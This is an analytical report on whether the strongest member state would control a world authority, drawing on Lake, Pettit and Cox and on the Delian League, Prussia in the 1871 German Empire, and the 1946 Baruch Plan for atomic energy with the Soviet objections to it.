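# Who would run a world authority: great-power control in proposals for global institutions

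## The problem of the strongest member

Since the first months of the atomic age, scientists and governments have proposed putting dangerous technologies under international bodies with power over states. An old objection is that the most powerful member will run such a body whatever its charter says. The years 1944 to 1946 illustrate the problem. In July 1944, at Bretton Woods, delegates of 44 governments agreed under American leadership to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where votes would be weighted by contributions. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan; no other state would test one until 1949. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage dangerous atomic activities in every country. The United States thus had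 the only atomic weapons and the largest economy, and its officials had drafted much of the plans for governing both.

Americans disagreed about whether to share the bomb at all. *The Atomic Bomb*, a legal commentary of the period, asked who should control the weapon, manufacture it or prevent individual nations from using it. According to the commentary, nearly all the scientists, the CIO (a federation of trade unions) and apparently the British government thought the secret impossible to keep and wanted to "internationalize" manufacture, while President Truman and the military authorities disagreed. It added that those who favoured international manufacture seemed to regard the UN Security Council as a suitable body. That view assumes that such a council acts for the world rather than for its leading members, which is the point in dispute.

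According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Soviet leaders opposed Western proposals for world government as attempts to impose "American monopolistic capitalism" on the world. They had their own reasons for saying so, but the objection may still be sound and needs to be examined on its merits.

### The basic terms

A world authority is an international body with binding power over states in at least one field. Governments would have had to obey the Atomic Development Authority, for example, on uranium and reactors but on little else. A world government has general power of this kind. The philosopher John Rawls used the term to mean "a unified political regime with the legal powers normally exercised by central governments". Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, set four conditions: compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament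 of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some form of central leadership.

No world government has existed, so the examples are all proposals. Albert Einstein's 1946 proposal is near the border between a world authority and a world government. He wanted a government that could settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and that alone held offensive weapons. Its list of tasks was short, but a body with the only offensive weapons on earth could get its way on any subject it chose. The border therefore depends on the means of enforcement as well as the list of tasks.

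States would surrender sovereignty to either kind of body. In the classic formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), sovereignty is supreme legal coercive authority over a particular population and territory. A sovereign France, for example, decides for itself whether to mine uranium in France. States can also surrender sovereignty in some fields and keep it in others. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a world government that would divide final authority with states in this way.

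In the study of international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states, which need not mean disorder. Two countries cooperate under anarchy when they honour a fishing treaty that no court could compel either of them to keep. Hobbes thought leagues between sovereigns lawful and "profitable for the time they last". Hierarchy is a relation in which one party has a recognised right to command another. The US federal government has such a right over Ohio, which may not keep warships in peacetime without the consent of Congress. *Freedom from Attack*, Time's article on international policing, quotes the constitutional clause that imposes this limit.

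Hegemony lies between the two. One dominant state leads an order, and the others accept its leadership at least in part. They owe it no obedience, but comply because they gain from its leadership or fear its displeasure. The usual example is the United States' leadership of the Western states after 1945. Some writers openly recommended such leadership, though often by several states rather than one. An American contributor to The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion* held that the "hegemonous nations" of a victorious global alliance "must create the core of power" on which a world order would rest.

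Voting rules in an international body reflect the rank of its member states. A veto lets a single member stop a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the Charter allows punishment "only by concurrence of each of the five great powers". A member can use its veto to protect itself and its friends, but not to make others act. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, based for example on contribution, as in the International Monetary Fund, or on population. A member with enough votes effectively has a veto. If decisions need 70 votes out of 100, a member with 40 can block any decision, though it cannot pass one alone.

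Neither device removes the difficulty. Niebuhr (1942), an American theologian who wrote widely on world politics, warned that unchecked dominant power could bring a new tyranny, but that rules letting small nations settle policies "which they lacked the power to implement" could just as surely bring a new anarchy.

### The argument in five premises

The objection usually appears as an aside or an accusation. Stated in full, it has five premises. The wording here is a reconstruction, because writers who accept parts of the argument seldom put them together.

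1. A body that controls a dangerous technology must be able to stop its strongest member from misusing it.
2. To stop that member the body needs force, either borrowed from its members or its own.
3. If the force is borrowed, the strongest member is either exempt from the rules or in charge of applying them.
4. If the force is the body's own, whoever controls the body's decisions rules everyone else.
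5. A strong state joins only a body that it controls.

So the body is either powerless over its strongest member or somebody's instrument.

Premises 2 to 4 are enough to produce this dilemma, and the fifth rules out one way of escaping it. Suppose the body has an army commanded by a majority of small states. That majority then controls the body, which many people would prefer to control by Washington or Moscow. But the strongest state can foresee this and stays out, so the body has no authority over it.

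The demand that the body be able to stop its strongest member rests on that member's ability to do the most harm. In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons. An authority that could stop every other state would have turned a temporary American lead into a lasting monopoly with international approval. Baruch formally accepted this point. He wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, and he made no exception for his own country.

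States keep many agreements without force, but Baruch thought that no one would have faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and asked for "an international law with teeth in it". Niebuhr had already made a similar complaint about wartime planners. Some of them hoped that legally denying national sovereignty would be enough to maintain "law without force". Others imagined an international police drawing on a central pool of power "without asking what tributaries are to fill the pool". Earlier plans had been clearer about where the force would come from. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, whose project for a European federation appeared in 1713, wanted the members to take up arms together, at common expense, against any state that defied their congress. His federation would have relied on its members' forces, while Einstein's world government would have had its own.

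A world authority that borrows its forces from its members will struggle to use them against the strongest member. Suppose that one member has half the military strength of the whole membership. If the body orders action against this member, the others can at best match it, and only if they all take part. If the body orders action against someone else, the same member supplies the largest contingent and can largely decide when the action takes place and on what terms. Time's article describes a confederation's strength as "entirely borrowed", so that it either acts as "a vigilante committee for its strong members" or, like the League of Nations between the world wars, does not act at all. Any international organisation without an army has the same weakness. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* points out that such an organisation must ask governments for troops each time it needs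 them, and governments agree or refuse according to their interests.

An army of its own would free the body from dependence on the states that lend it troops, but the body could then dominate its members. According to Time, a strong world government would have to be the master of its members, able to tax, jail and protect people directly. *Collective Security* says that with its own army, the United Nations "would already be a world government". Even if an authority were meant only to control atomic energy, troops that could close a reactor on the strongest member's territory against its will could also enforce a tariff or install a cabinet there. Only the rules for giving orders, and the people who apply those rules, would confine the troops to atomic energy.

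Writers who fear this outcome differ over who the master would be. Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), feared a universal monarch whose despotism would end "in the graveyard of freedom". Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist theorist of international relations, thought a world government could itself be the master, since it would pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of states' interests and freedom. Niebuhr, in *World Community and World Government* (republished in 2021), traced the problem to the lack of a world community. Governments "presuppose community and in turn perfect it", he wrote, but cannot create it. Without that community, he feared, a world government would have to rule by authoritarian means.

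The claim that a strong state joins only what it controls depends on the state's outside option, meaning what it would have if it stayed out of an agreement or left it. In 1946 the United States could stay out and remain, for some years, the only state with the bomb. Baruch told the Commission that a country "must have more than words to reassure it" before it gives up "any winning weapons". Control of the new body would be the surest reassurance. Jean-Jacques Rousseau admired the reasoning of Saint-Pierre's plan but thought that the sovereigns of Europe would never agree to it. He believed that only a revolution could establish such a federation, and he was unsure whether to hope for one. Alexander Wendt, a contemporary theorist who considers a world state inevitable, concedes that the powerful states may resist it most. Declarations of support are weak evidence that strong states would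 accept such a plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of atomic policy from 1944 to 1951, found that radical schemes can win support that is broad but "tenuous and cynical".

Advocates of world government usually reply that the American states entered a union that none of them controlled. Niebuhr granted that this history comes closer to the advocates' pattern than any other. But he added that the states gave up sovereignty in the heat of a desperate conflict, many with mental reservations, and that it took a civil war to make the union irrevocable. Time's article gives the same warning about the Civil War. The example therefore shows that strong members can end up under a common government, but it is much weaker evidence that they will do so peacefully.

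Niebuhr accepted much of the argument without giving up on world organisation. He thought some dominant power had to be its organising centre, and that any workable scheme would therefore be accused of imperialism. He asked for checks on the dominant power, with a constitutional voice for the smaller nations, so that its power would not become "vexatious". This is a lower standard than freedom from great-power influence, and it may be the only one available. Whether even this is attainable depends on the argument's premises, each of which is open to doubt.

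1. A body might control a technology well enough without being able to stop its strongest member, if it could expose a violation early enough for other states to protect themselves.
2. Force may be less central than the argument supposes, since governments follow many rules from interest or habit, and a passage in the Gifford Lectures treats enforcement as "an insurance against its failure" rather than the essence of government.
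3. Borrowed force need not leave the strongest member exempt or in charge if the remaining members are together stronger than it is and have committed themselves in advance to act.
4. A body with its own force may have no single controller, because a constitution can divide command among organs that restrain one another, and Wendt denies that a world state would need "one leader whose decisions are final".
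5. A strong state may join a body that it does not control if it expects its lead to shrink, as Wendt thinks the great powers will when smaller ones acquire more destructive weapons.

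## The difference between influence, leadership and domination

Niebuhr's standard of a dominant power held in check by a constitution makes sense only if leading differs from dominating. Influence is milder than either. A state influences others when it changes what they do by argument, by example or by offers they can safely refuse, and every member of an international body does some of this. A state leads when others regularly follow it for reasons of their own. It dominates them when it can interfere with them at will, whether or not it does.

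The power of a strong state that behaves well is hard to classify as influence, leadership or domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early example from Dante, who argued in the fourteenth century that a single ruler of the whole earth would keep the peace among its kings, because a man who possesses everything has nothing left to want. For a modern example, suppose that one state supplies all the inspectors of an atomic authority and for twenty years sends them only where the rules require. The accounts of power given by the political scientists David Lake and Robert Cox and the philosopher Philip Pettit imply different judgments of that state.

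### Order in exchange for obedience

Lake argues that relations between states are full of hierarchy, whereas most theorists of international relations start from anarchy. In his account, a dominant state supplies order, for example by deterring attacks on a weaker state, and in return the weaker state obeys it within some range of policy. The dominant state's right to command comes from this bargain, since no law stands above both states. Lake distinguishes colonialism from modern alliances by how much sovereignty the weaker side gives up. Colonies fit awkwardly into this scheme, since most of them never agreed to such a bargain.

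If the bargain is real, a state that trusts its protector should arm less. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, tested this on many countries and found that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of their economic output on defence than other states do. He concluded that "subordination pays". The result is good evidence that weaker states get by with fewer arms of their own, but much weaker evidence that the bargain is fair, because a state whose protector has disarmed it will also spend little on defence.

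American military bases are among Lake's measures of hierarchy, and they raise a similar doubt, because a count of bases would treat host countries alike whether or not they could close them. France told American forces to leave its territory in 1966, and they had gone by the following year. Cuba's government has demanded the return of Guantánamo Bay for decades, but the United States stays there under a lease that Cuba cannot end alone.

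On Lake's account, the state with the inspectors leads rather than dominates, because the other members gain security, accept its right to inspect and can stop accepting it if the inspectors abuse their position. The leading state therefore has a motive for restraint. John Ikenberry, an American theorist of international order, has made this motive part of a theory of how strong states bind themselves.

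Lake later changed his description of who makes the bargain. In *Indirect Rule*, the parties are the dominant state and an allied group inside the weaker one. The group adopts policies that the dominant state prefers and receives its support in return. Lake's cases are Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century, Western Europe after 1945 and the Arab Middle East since 1979. Fordham, a political scientist who reviewed the book, notes that such an arrangement leaves the opposing faction worse off and so creates hostility to the dominant state. This matters for any international body whose members join by government signature, because a government may sign because the strongest member keeps it in office. Its signature is then weak evidence of what its people would accept.

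### Power that nobody checks

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which takes the slave as its model of an unfree person. A slave with a kind master may never be hit or even given a harsh order. He is still unfree, because the master has unchecked power to interfere with him, and his comforts depend on keeping the master in a good mood. By the same reasoning, interference need not be domination if the people subject to it control it. A tax takes money from citizens against their immediate wishes, but citizens who can vote the government out are not in the slave's position.

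In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit applies this to whole peoples. He assumes the world will continue to have many states, and he wants none of them to dominate its own members. He also wants no people to be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. Like Waltz, he thus counts the international body among the possible sources of domination.

Lanoszka (2013) argues in *Beyond consent and coercion* that it is conceptually unsound to classify international hierarchies by how much consent and coercion they contain. Drawing on the republican idea of domination, he would ask instead whether a hierarchy features it. The Guantánamo lease illustrates the difficulty of judging consent. A Cuban government agreed to the lease in 1903, when American troops had only recently left the island and the Cuban constitution gave the United States a right to intervene.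 It is hard to settle how free that consent was, but much easier to establish that no later Cuban government has been able to withdraw it.

On this view, the state that controls the inspectors dominates the other members if it could redirect the inspectors without penalty, for example to copy industrial secrets. This holds even after twenty years of good conduct. The state would not dominate the other members if they could dismiss the inspectors by a vote, even if they never held one.

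Critics can object that almost everyone dominates someone by this standard. The United States could invade Canada tomorrow, so it would seem to dominate Canada however it behaves. A republican can answer that "at will" means without serious consequences, and that the United States would face serious consequences if it invaded Canada. But this answer makes domination a matter of degree, and a strong state will nearly always have some of it. Critics can also object that whoever checks a power has power too, as in the case of the army commanded by a majority of small states. The republican remedy is to let people contest each use of the power they are subject to, which demands much more of a charter than moving votes from one member to another.

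Formal controls may also be less effective than they appear. *Globalising sovereignty* (Thomas 2015) tested the assumptions behind Pettit's theory against the practice of international institutions, mostly in economic law. Economic law is a hard test for the theory because a government may have the right to refuse a loan's conditions but no other way to pay its bills.

### Rule through consent

On the republican view, domination requires a master, an agent with the power to interfere. Cox looked for power in cases where nobody seems to be giving orders, which he knew at first hand as a former official of the International Labour Organization. His essay *Gramsci, hegemony, and international relations* (1983) starts from the notebooks that Antonio Gramsci, a former leader of the Italian Communist Party, wrote in a fascist prison between 1929 and 1935. Gramsci wanted to understand capitalist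 societies and the meaning of fascism, including why workers in the West had not followed the Russian example. He thought that the ruling class there governed chiefly through schools, churches, newspapers and habits of thought, with the police in reserve, and that it also made real concessions, so that its leadership seemed to be in everyone's interest.

Cox applied this idea to the world. In his sense, a strong state has hegemony, rather than only leadership, when its leading classes have spread their way of organising production and politics to other countries, whose own elites come to regard it as natural. He thought Britain had hegemony in the middle of the nineteenth century and the United States had it for about twenty years after 1945. Between those periods, strong states competed and none had hegemony.

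International organisations are central to Cox's argument. He describes them as products of the hegemonic order that carry the rules that help it expand and make its norms look legitimate. In his account, they also recruit talented people from poorer countries, who may arrive hoping to change the system but end up working within it, and they absorb hostile ideas and make them harmless. His example was "self-reliance", which began as a call for poor countries to choose their own course of development. International agencies adopted the term but used it for do-it-yourself welfare schemes.

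On this account, the good conduct of the atomic authority's inspectors also needs explaining. They went only where the rules required, but somebody had decided that the rules would cover uranium mines in one country and not bomb stockpiles in another. If every member sees this division as merely technical, the leading state has no need to misuse the inspectors, and its benevolence helps it rule. Redrafting the charter would not end this kind of rule. Cox hoped instead for new coalitions within individual countries, which might eventually overturn international structures.

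The argument's weakness is that it is hard to prove wrong. Open resistance to the leading state counts as evidence of its power, and willing agreement seems to count as evidence of even deeper power. A follower of Cox therefore needs independent evidence, such as records of alternatives that the leading state kept off the agenda, or a rule that weaker members first opposed and later defended without gaining anything from it. Without such evidence, nobody can tell a hegemonic idea from one that people accept on its merits, as an inspector from any country might accept that uranium mines need watching.

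Lake, Pettit and Cox disagree partly about which point in time matters. Lake judges a relation by the current exchange, so a benevolent leading state passes his test. Pettit judges it by what the stronger party could do next, so the same state fails unless somebody can check it. Cox looks at how the terms came to seem acceptable, which the state's good behaviour does not settle.

### Five working questions

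None of these writers offers a test that a reader could apply to a charter. The five questions below are this report's own working test, drawn from all three accounts, for use on any international institution.

1. Can one member block decisions? It may have a formal veto or enough votes to amount to one.
2. Can it carry its own proposals against the rest? A member that can do this governs through the body. It may need no majority of its own if it can count on dependent allies.
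3. Does it hold the plants, staff and secrets? A member that operates the equipment can act without a decision, or leave a decision unexecuted. Cox's concern enters here too, because the staff usually draft the proposals.
4. Can it be punished? If the rules bind the weaker members and only advise the strongest, the strongest has the kind master's position in Pettit's example.
5. Can it leave more cheaply than the others? Lake's bargain stays a bargain only while the weaker party can end it. If the strongest member alone can afford to go, it can reopen the terms whenever it likes.

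The answers matter most in combination. A small state with a veto can obstruct the other members without dominating them. A state that holds the equipment, is safe from punishment and could leave without losing much may dominate even with a single vote. The questions do not capture everything in Cox's account, since a body could do well on all five and still work from assumptions that its founder supplied, but a reader can usually answer them from documents and events.

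### Athens and its allies

The Delian League's formal arrangements would have looked harmless. Athens and many other Greek cities, most on the islands and coasts of the Aegean, formed the league in 478–477 BC to continue the war against Persia. The Athenian historian Thucydides, the main source for its early years, writes that Athens led allies who were at first independent and who deliberated in common meetings on the island of Delos, where the treasury was also kept. Athens decided which cities should supply ships and which should pay money, and Athenian officials collected the payments. Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents.

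Thucydides has envoys from the allied city of Mytilene say in a speech that the allies had equal votes. Historians disagree about whether Athens cast one vote among the rest or dealt with an allied council that met without it. Athens would have had a veto under the second arrangement, but it did not have a majority of the votes under either.

The allies gave up their ships gradually. Many cities disliked long service at sea and chose to pay instead. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, and its crews gained experience while the allies lost it. Thucydides blamed the allies themselves for lacking the means and training to fight when they later rebelled. Naxos tried to leave around 470 BC, and Athens besieged it until it came back. Thasos revolted in 465 BC in a quarrel over trading posts and a mine. It held out into a third year, then had to pull down its walls and hand over its fleet. In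 454 BC Athens moved the treasury from Delos to Athens. Historians infer the date from inscriptions, starting that year, that list the sixtieth of each payment given to the goddess Athena. When war with Sparta broke out in 431 BC, only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still provided ships.

The change would have counted as a success for the allies in Lake's statistics, because they were now spending less on arms. According to Plutarch, who wrote more than five centuries later, the Athenian leader Pericles made a similar defence, telling his critics that Athens owed the allies no account of their money as long as it kept the Persians away. This is a plain exchange of order for obedience. But the allies could no longer inspect the accounts, refuse to pay or leave, and Thucydides has Pericles compare the empire to a tyranny that would be dangerous to let go.

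The meetings gave the allies little protection. In Thucydides' account, the Mytilenean envoys complained that the allies could never unite because there were too many voters. They added that the equal votes had helped Athens, which could argue that cities with their own vote would not have joined its campaigns unwillingly. The meetings are a strong example of Cox's point that an institution can make its leader's power look legitimate.

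No surviving source records an amendment to the league's founding terms, and they may have been the same in 454 BC as in 477 BC. Thucydides remarks that Athens broke with established practice when it subdued Naxos, and Athens also imposed new oaths of obedience on particular cities, such as Chalcis, after defeating them. But it already had the fleet by then. The alliance became an empire largely through payments that its original rules allowed.

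### Prussia in the German Empire

The German Empire of 1871 had a written constitution, so its rules are easier to establish than the Delian League's. Twenty-five states sent delegations to the empire's Federal Council. The *Constitution of the German Empire*, in German History in Documents and Images, divides the votes as follows.

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| Prussia | 17 |
| Bavaria | 6 |
| Saxony and Württemberg | 4 each |
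| Baden and Hesse | 3 each |
| Mecklenburg-Schwerin and Brunswick | 2 each |
| Seventeen other states | 1 each |
| Total | 58 |

Prussia had 29% of the votes, although Balfour, in *Second Reich 1871–1918*, puts its share of both area and population at about five-eighths. On these figures it was the most under-represented member of the Council. Each state had to cast all its votes the same way.

Fourteen votes were enough to defeat a constitutional change, so Prussia could block any amendment alone. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had exactly fourteen votes between them and could do the same if they voted together. Prussia could also block changes on military and naval affairs and certain taxes, because the Prussian king held the presidency, whose vote prevailed whenever it was cast to keep existing arrangements.

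Carrying a proposal was harder. The Council took ordinary decisions by simple majority, with the presidency deciding a tie, so in a full vote Prussia needed 29 votes, twelve of them from other states. According to Balfour, Prussian territory surrounded twelve of the smaller states. Each had at least one vote, so together they could supply the twelve votes Prussia lacked. They did not always vote with Prussia, and in 1877 the Council chose Leipzig over Berlin as the seat of the empire's supreme court against Prussia's wishes. Voting-power indices measure this kind of gap between a member's share of the votes and its effect on results, but they would not include pressures such as a small state's only railway running through Prussia.

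Most of Prussia's control came from other articles of the constitution. The King of Prussia was also German Emperor. He appointed the chancellor, who presided over the Council. The chancellor was almost always Prussia's minister president as well, and in that role he directed Prussia's seventeen votes. The Emperor commanded the navy and the army in war and peace, although Bavaria had kept command of its own troops in peacetime by treaty. German soldiers swore to obey him unconditionally. Orders issued for the Prussian army went to the commanders of the other contingents "for observance", and their uniforms followed the Prussian cut.

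The constitution allowed the empire to use force against a member state that neglected its duties. The Council would decide on the action and the Emperor would carry it out. This threat was credible against Saxony but not against Prussia, because the Emperor was also King of Prussia and would have had to march on his own capital.

The preamble describes the federation as "everlasting", and no article provides for leaving it. Prussia had already disregarded a similar commitment. The German Confederation, the looser union of German states that existed until 1866, was also meant to be permanent. When its assembly voted that year to mobilise against Prussia, Prussia declared the Confederation dissolved, defeated Austria and its German allies within weeks, and then annexed several of its opponents. Of the seventeen votes that the constitution of 1871 gives Prussia, thirteen are "the former votes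 of Hanover, Electoral Hesse, Holstein, Nassau, and Frankfurt", all of which Prussia took over in 1866.

Some of the other governments had special rights that nobody could alter without their consent, and every law also needed a majority in the Reichstag, a parliament elected by universal male suffrage whose members took no instructions from any government. Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor, maintained that the princes were subordinate to the empire and its Federal Council, not to the Emperor. His position had some legal basis, and Balfour calls the Emperor the senior of the German princes rather than their superior. In practice, however, Prussia could block measures, could usually find the votes to pass them, commanded most of the armed force and had nobody to fear if it broke the rules.

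Prussia's share of the votes was a poor measure of its control over Germany. In the North German Confederation, the empire's predecessor from 1867 to 1870, Prussia held about 40% of the votes. Its share fell to 29% in 1871, just as it was extending its command to the southern armies. After the revolution of 1918, the republican constitution allowed Prussia up to 40% again, but it had less control than under the empire because its king no longer headed the state and the army.

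## Equal votes and no veto: the Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan divided votes far more evenly than the German Empire, which Prussia ran with a minority of the votes. It gave the United States, the strongest state, one vote among many and took away its veto over punishments. The Soviet Union replied that the plan would place the world's atomic industry under American control.

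### What the plan proposed

Baruch took most of his plan from a report that the State Department had released in March 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led its technical consultants. They started from the fact that making reactor fuel takes most of the same steps as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a plant's owners intended. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how the consultants avoided this guesswork by assigning every dangerous step, from the uranium mine onwards, to the Atomic Development Authority. A government that took one of these steps itself would break the rules whatever it intended. Governments could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under the Authority's licence.

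The Acheson-Lilienthal report set out no punishments. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, its drafters left enforcement out on purpose to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. One of them did work through an imaginary case in which the ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to seize the Authority's plant in his country. He needs about a year to make a bomb. The Authority raises the alarm, and during that year its other members go to war against him with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first.

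Baruch, a financier of seventy-five who had advised several presidents, thought an alarm was too little. He put the warning time at between three months and a year, and he expected new technology to shorten it. He therefore wanted the treaty to promise punishment. The American delegation listed the main offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material fit for one
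- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

The Security Council would decide how to respond, and no permanent member could block the decision. The Council then had eleven members with one vote each and needed seven votes to act. Baruch's speech contained no voting rule for the Authority's own board, which would have directed its daily work.

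The American delegation defended the clause in a memorandum of July 1946. It argued that states would give up the veto freely, by signing this one treaty, and would keep it on every other subject. It also pointed to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which lets states defend themselves and one another against armed attack. It suggested that the treaty might count some preparations for atomic war as such an attack, which would have let states act without a vote in the Security Council.

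The clause applied to every state, but its drafters had the Soviet Union in mind. Wu writes that Americans strongly believed violations would most likely come from the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and that frequent Soviet vetoes in the Council's first months had reinforced their distrust. She also suggests that Baruch had a personal reason. He had wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, but the Secretary of State had refused, and he may have looked to punishment for the security he had hoped to get from general disarmament.

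### The bombs go last

The Authority would have taken over in stages. Neither Baruch nor the Acheson-Lilienthal report drew up a full timetable, but the order was roughly as follows.

1. During the negotiations, the United States would release only the information that other delegates needed to understand the subject.
2. After ratification, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
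3. It would then take over dangerous activities one by one, and the United States would hand over the plants and knowledge that each step required.
4. Governments would give up their bombs once the safeguards in operation protected every member.

Under the 1946 plan, the United States would give up its bombs only in the last step, and nobody set a date for that step. In his letter accompanying the report, Acheson said that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. A later decision "of the highest policy" would settle the matter.

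The Americans had a serious reason for this order. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, argued that surrendering the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger military power, because it was keeping its large armies while the United States sent its soldiers home. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Acheson saw the early stages as a test, after which the United States could stop if others had acted in bad faith. Lilienthal's consultants added a section on stages only because the committee insisted. The consultants feared that the section would build distrust into the plan and make the plan look American.

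In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States would have given up little until late in the process and could have stopped with little loss. The Commission later proposed that it should decide when each stage was complete. This would have denied the United States the formal right to prolong a stage, but the Commission had no way to make the United States hand over a bomb.

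### The Soviet case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June and 24 July 1946, and again in the Security Council on 5 March 1947. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, addressed the General Assembly on 29 October 1946. Together, their speeches contain four premises for the conclusion that the Authority would serve the United States, though neither man presented them as a single argument.

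The Soviet Union expected most members of the control body to side with the United States. In March 1947 Gromyko said that it could not count on the majority's goodwill. Soviet diplomats had already acted on this belief in Moscow in December 1945, before Baruch was appointed, when they agreed to a UN atomic commission on condition that it answered to the Security Council on security matters. The Department of Energy explains that the Soviet Union could veto any decision in the Council, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members were closer to the United States.

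*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) passes on a Soviet press report that Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico all announced their approval of the American proposals on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. Canada sat on the Commission but not on the Council, so the United States, counting its own vote, already had six of the seven votes the Council needed.

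These governments may have followed the United States for their own reasons rather than on its orders. Wu observes that a country without the bomb could either build one at great expense or accept terms from the only country that had it. Many were still recovering from the war and trusted American promises. A state outside such a majority still loses the vote, whatever the majority's reasons.

*The Authority would be independent of the Security Council.* Gromyko made this objection the centre of his speech of 24 July. As the Otago Daily Times reported in *Russia Rejects Plan* (1946), he held that the Council already had full power to control atomic energy and should take all final decisions. He said an independent agency was incompatible with the UN Charter, which rested on the sovereignty of states. His legal argument had some basis, since the Charter gives the Council primary responsibility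 for peace. It was weaker against the clause on punishment, because Baruch would have left that decision with the Council, though the Soviet Union would have lost its veto over it.

The Americans replied that controls would be useless if a state that had signed the treaty could veto action against itself. Baruch said in October 1946 that every treaty reduces sovereignty somewhat and that states sign treaties freely. This answers a complaint about coercion, but not the Soviet worry about what a hostile majority might do after the treaty was signed.

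The Soviet Union also objected that the plan would reach into its economy. In March 1947 Gromyko called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), a press report of the speech, reports him as saying that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. He had grounds for concern, since the Commission's report demanded that inspectors be able to enter and move about every member's territory "unhindered by national or local authorities". John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, had asked whether the plan might help to open up Soviet society, although Acheson discouraged the idea.

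American mining executives raised a similar objection and lobbied Baruch against international ownership. A member of his delegation warned that no country would accept it for important mines that produced uranium as a by-product. Baruch therefore replaced ownership of mines with a looser "dominion", whose form could vary from place to place. The majority in the Commission also tried to reassure the Soviet Union. The Commission's second report, in September 1947, proposed rules for search warrants and described the Authority's ownership as a trust on behalf of all the signatories. These provisions set real limits on the Authority, but the Soviet Union would have had to rely on the same majority to respect them.

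*The American monopoly would last through every stage.* Molotov told the General Assembly that the plan was designed to keep the monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with its own "and perhaps something else". Gromyko insisted in March 1947 that existing bombs be eliminated before states signed a control treaty. Soviet delegates kept asking when the United States would destroy its bombs, and the Commission's majority kept answering that this would happen when the safeguards gave security to all. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States had tested atomic weapons at Bikini, in the Pacific.

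In the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko combines his premises by describing the Baruch Plan as "a sort of international trust" under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would command as they saw fit. The charge about monopolies is the weakest part of his case, but his other premises do not depend on it. The Authority would have taken business away from private firms, which is why the mining executives opposed it.

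### The Soviet alternatives

Gromyko offered his own draft treaty on 19 June 1946. States would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them. They would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for offenders. In a second proposal, Gromyko called for two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to make states comply. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have had to destroy them all before anyone had agreed on a system of inspection.

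Many delegates read the draft as leaving punishment to each country's own courts. Gromyko denied this at a private meeting in July. In *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), the New Zealand Press Association reported him as saying that the Security Council could act against violators and, if necessary, impose sanctions. But he wanted to keep the veto. With it, the Council could have punished Sweden or Argentina, but the United States, the Soviet Union and the three other permanent members could each have blocked action against themselves.

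The Americans would not give up their atomic bombs in exchange for a promise. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. Gromyko later replied that the same objection applies to any treaty, since any treaty can be broken, yet states still sign treaties and benefit from them. His point is partly fair, but a government that has destroyed its atomic bombs might not discover a breach until another country threatens it with an atomic bomb, whereas a government that discovers a breach of a fishing treaty can respond the following season.

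In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further and proposed a control commission with its own inspectors. They would visit declared mines and plants at intervals and check their accounts, but would not live there, and governments would keep ownership. The control commission could also investigate suspected violations and make recommendations to governments and the Security Council. The United States thought the scheme amounted to "bookkeeping and reports". The majority of the UN Atomic Energy Commission found that it virtually ignored the danger of undeclared plants, and in April 1948 passed a resolution saying that the Soviet proposals disregarded existing technical knowledge.

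Britain gave perhaps the clearest defence of the majority's position. At the UN General Assembly's *323rd Plenary Meeting* (1950), the British delegate Gladwyn Jebb said he would welcome a temporary halt if it stopped production on both sides "and not merely on one side". He worried that a ban resting on good faith would bind open countries more tightly than closed ones, because journalists and legislators in open countries may expose a secret bomb factory. He admitted that the majority's plan might not be the best possible, but thought it the best anyone had yet devised.

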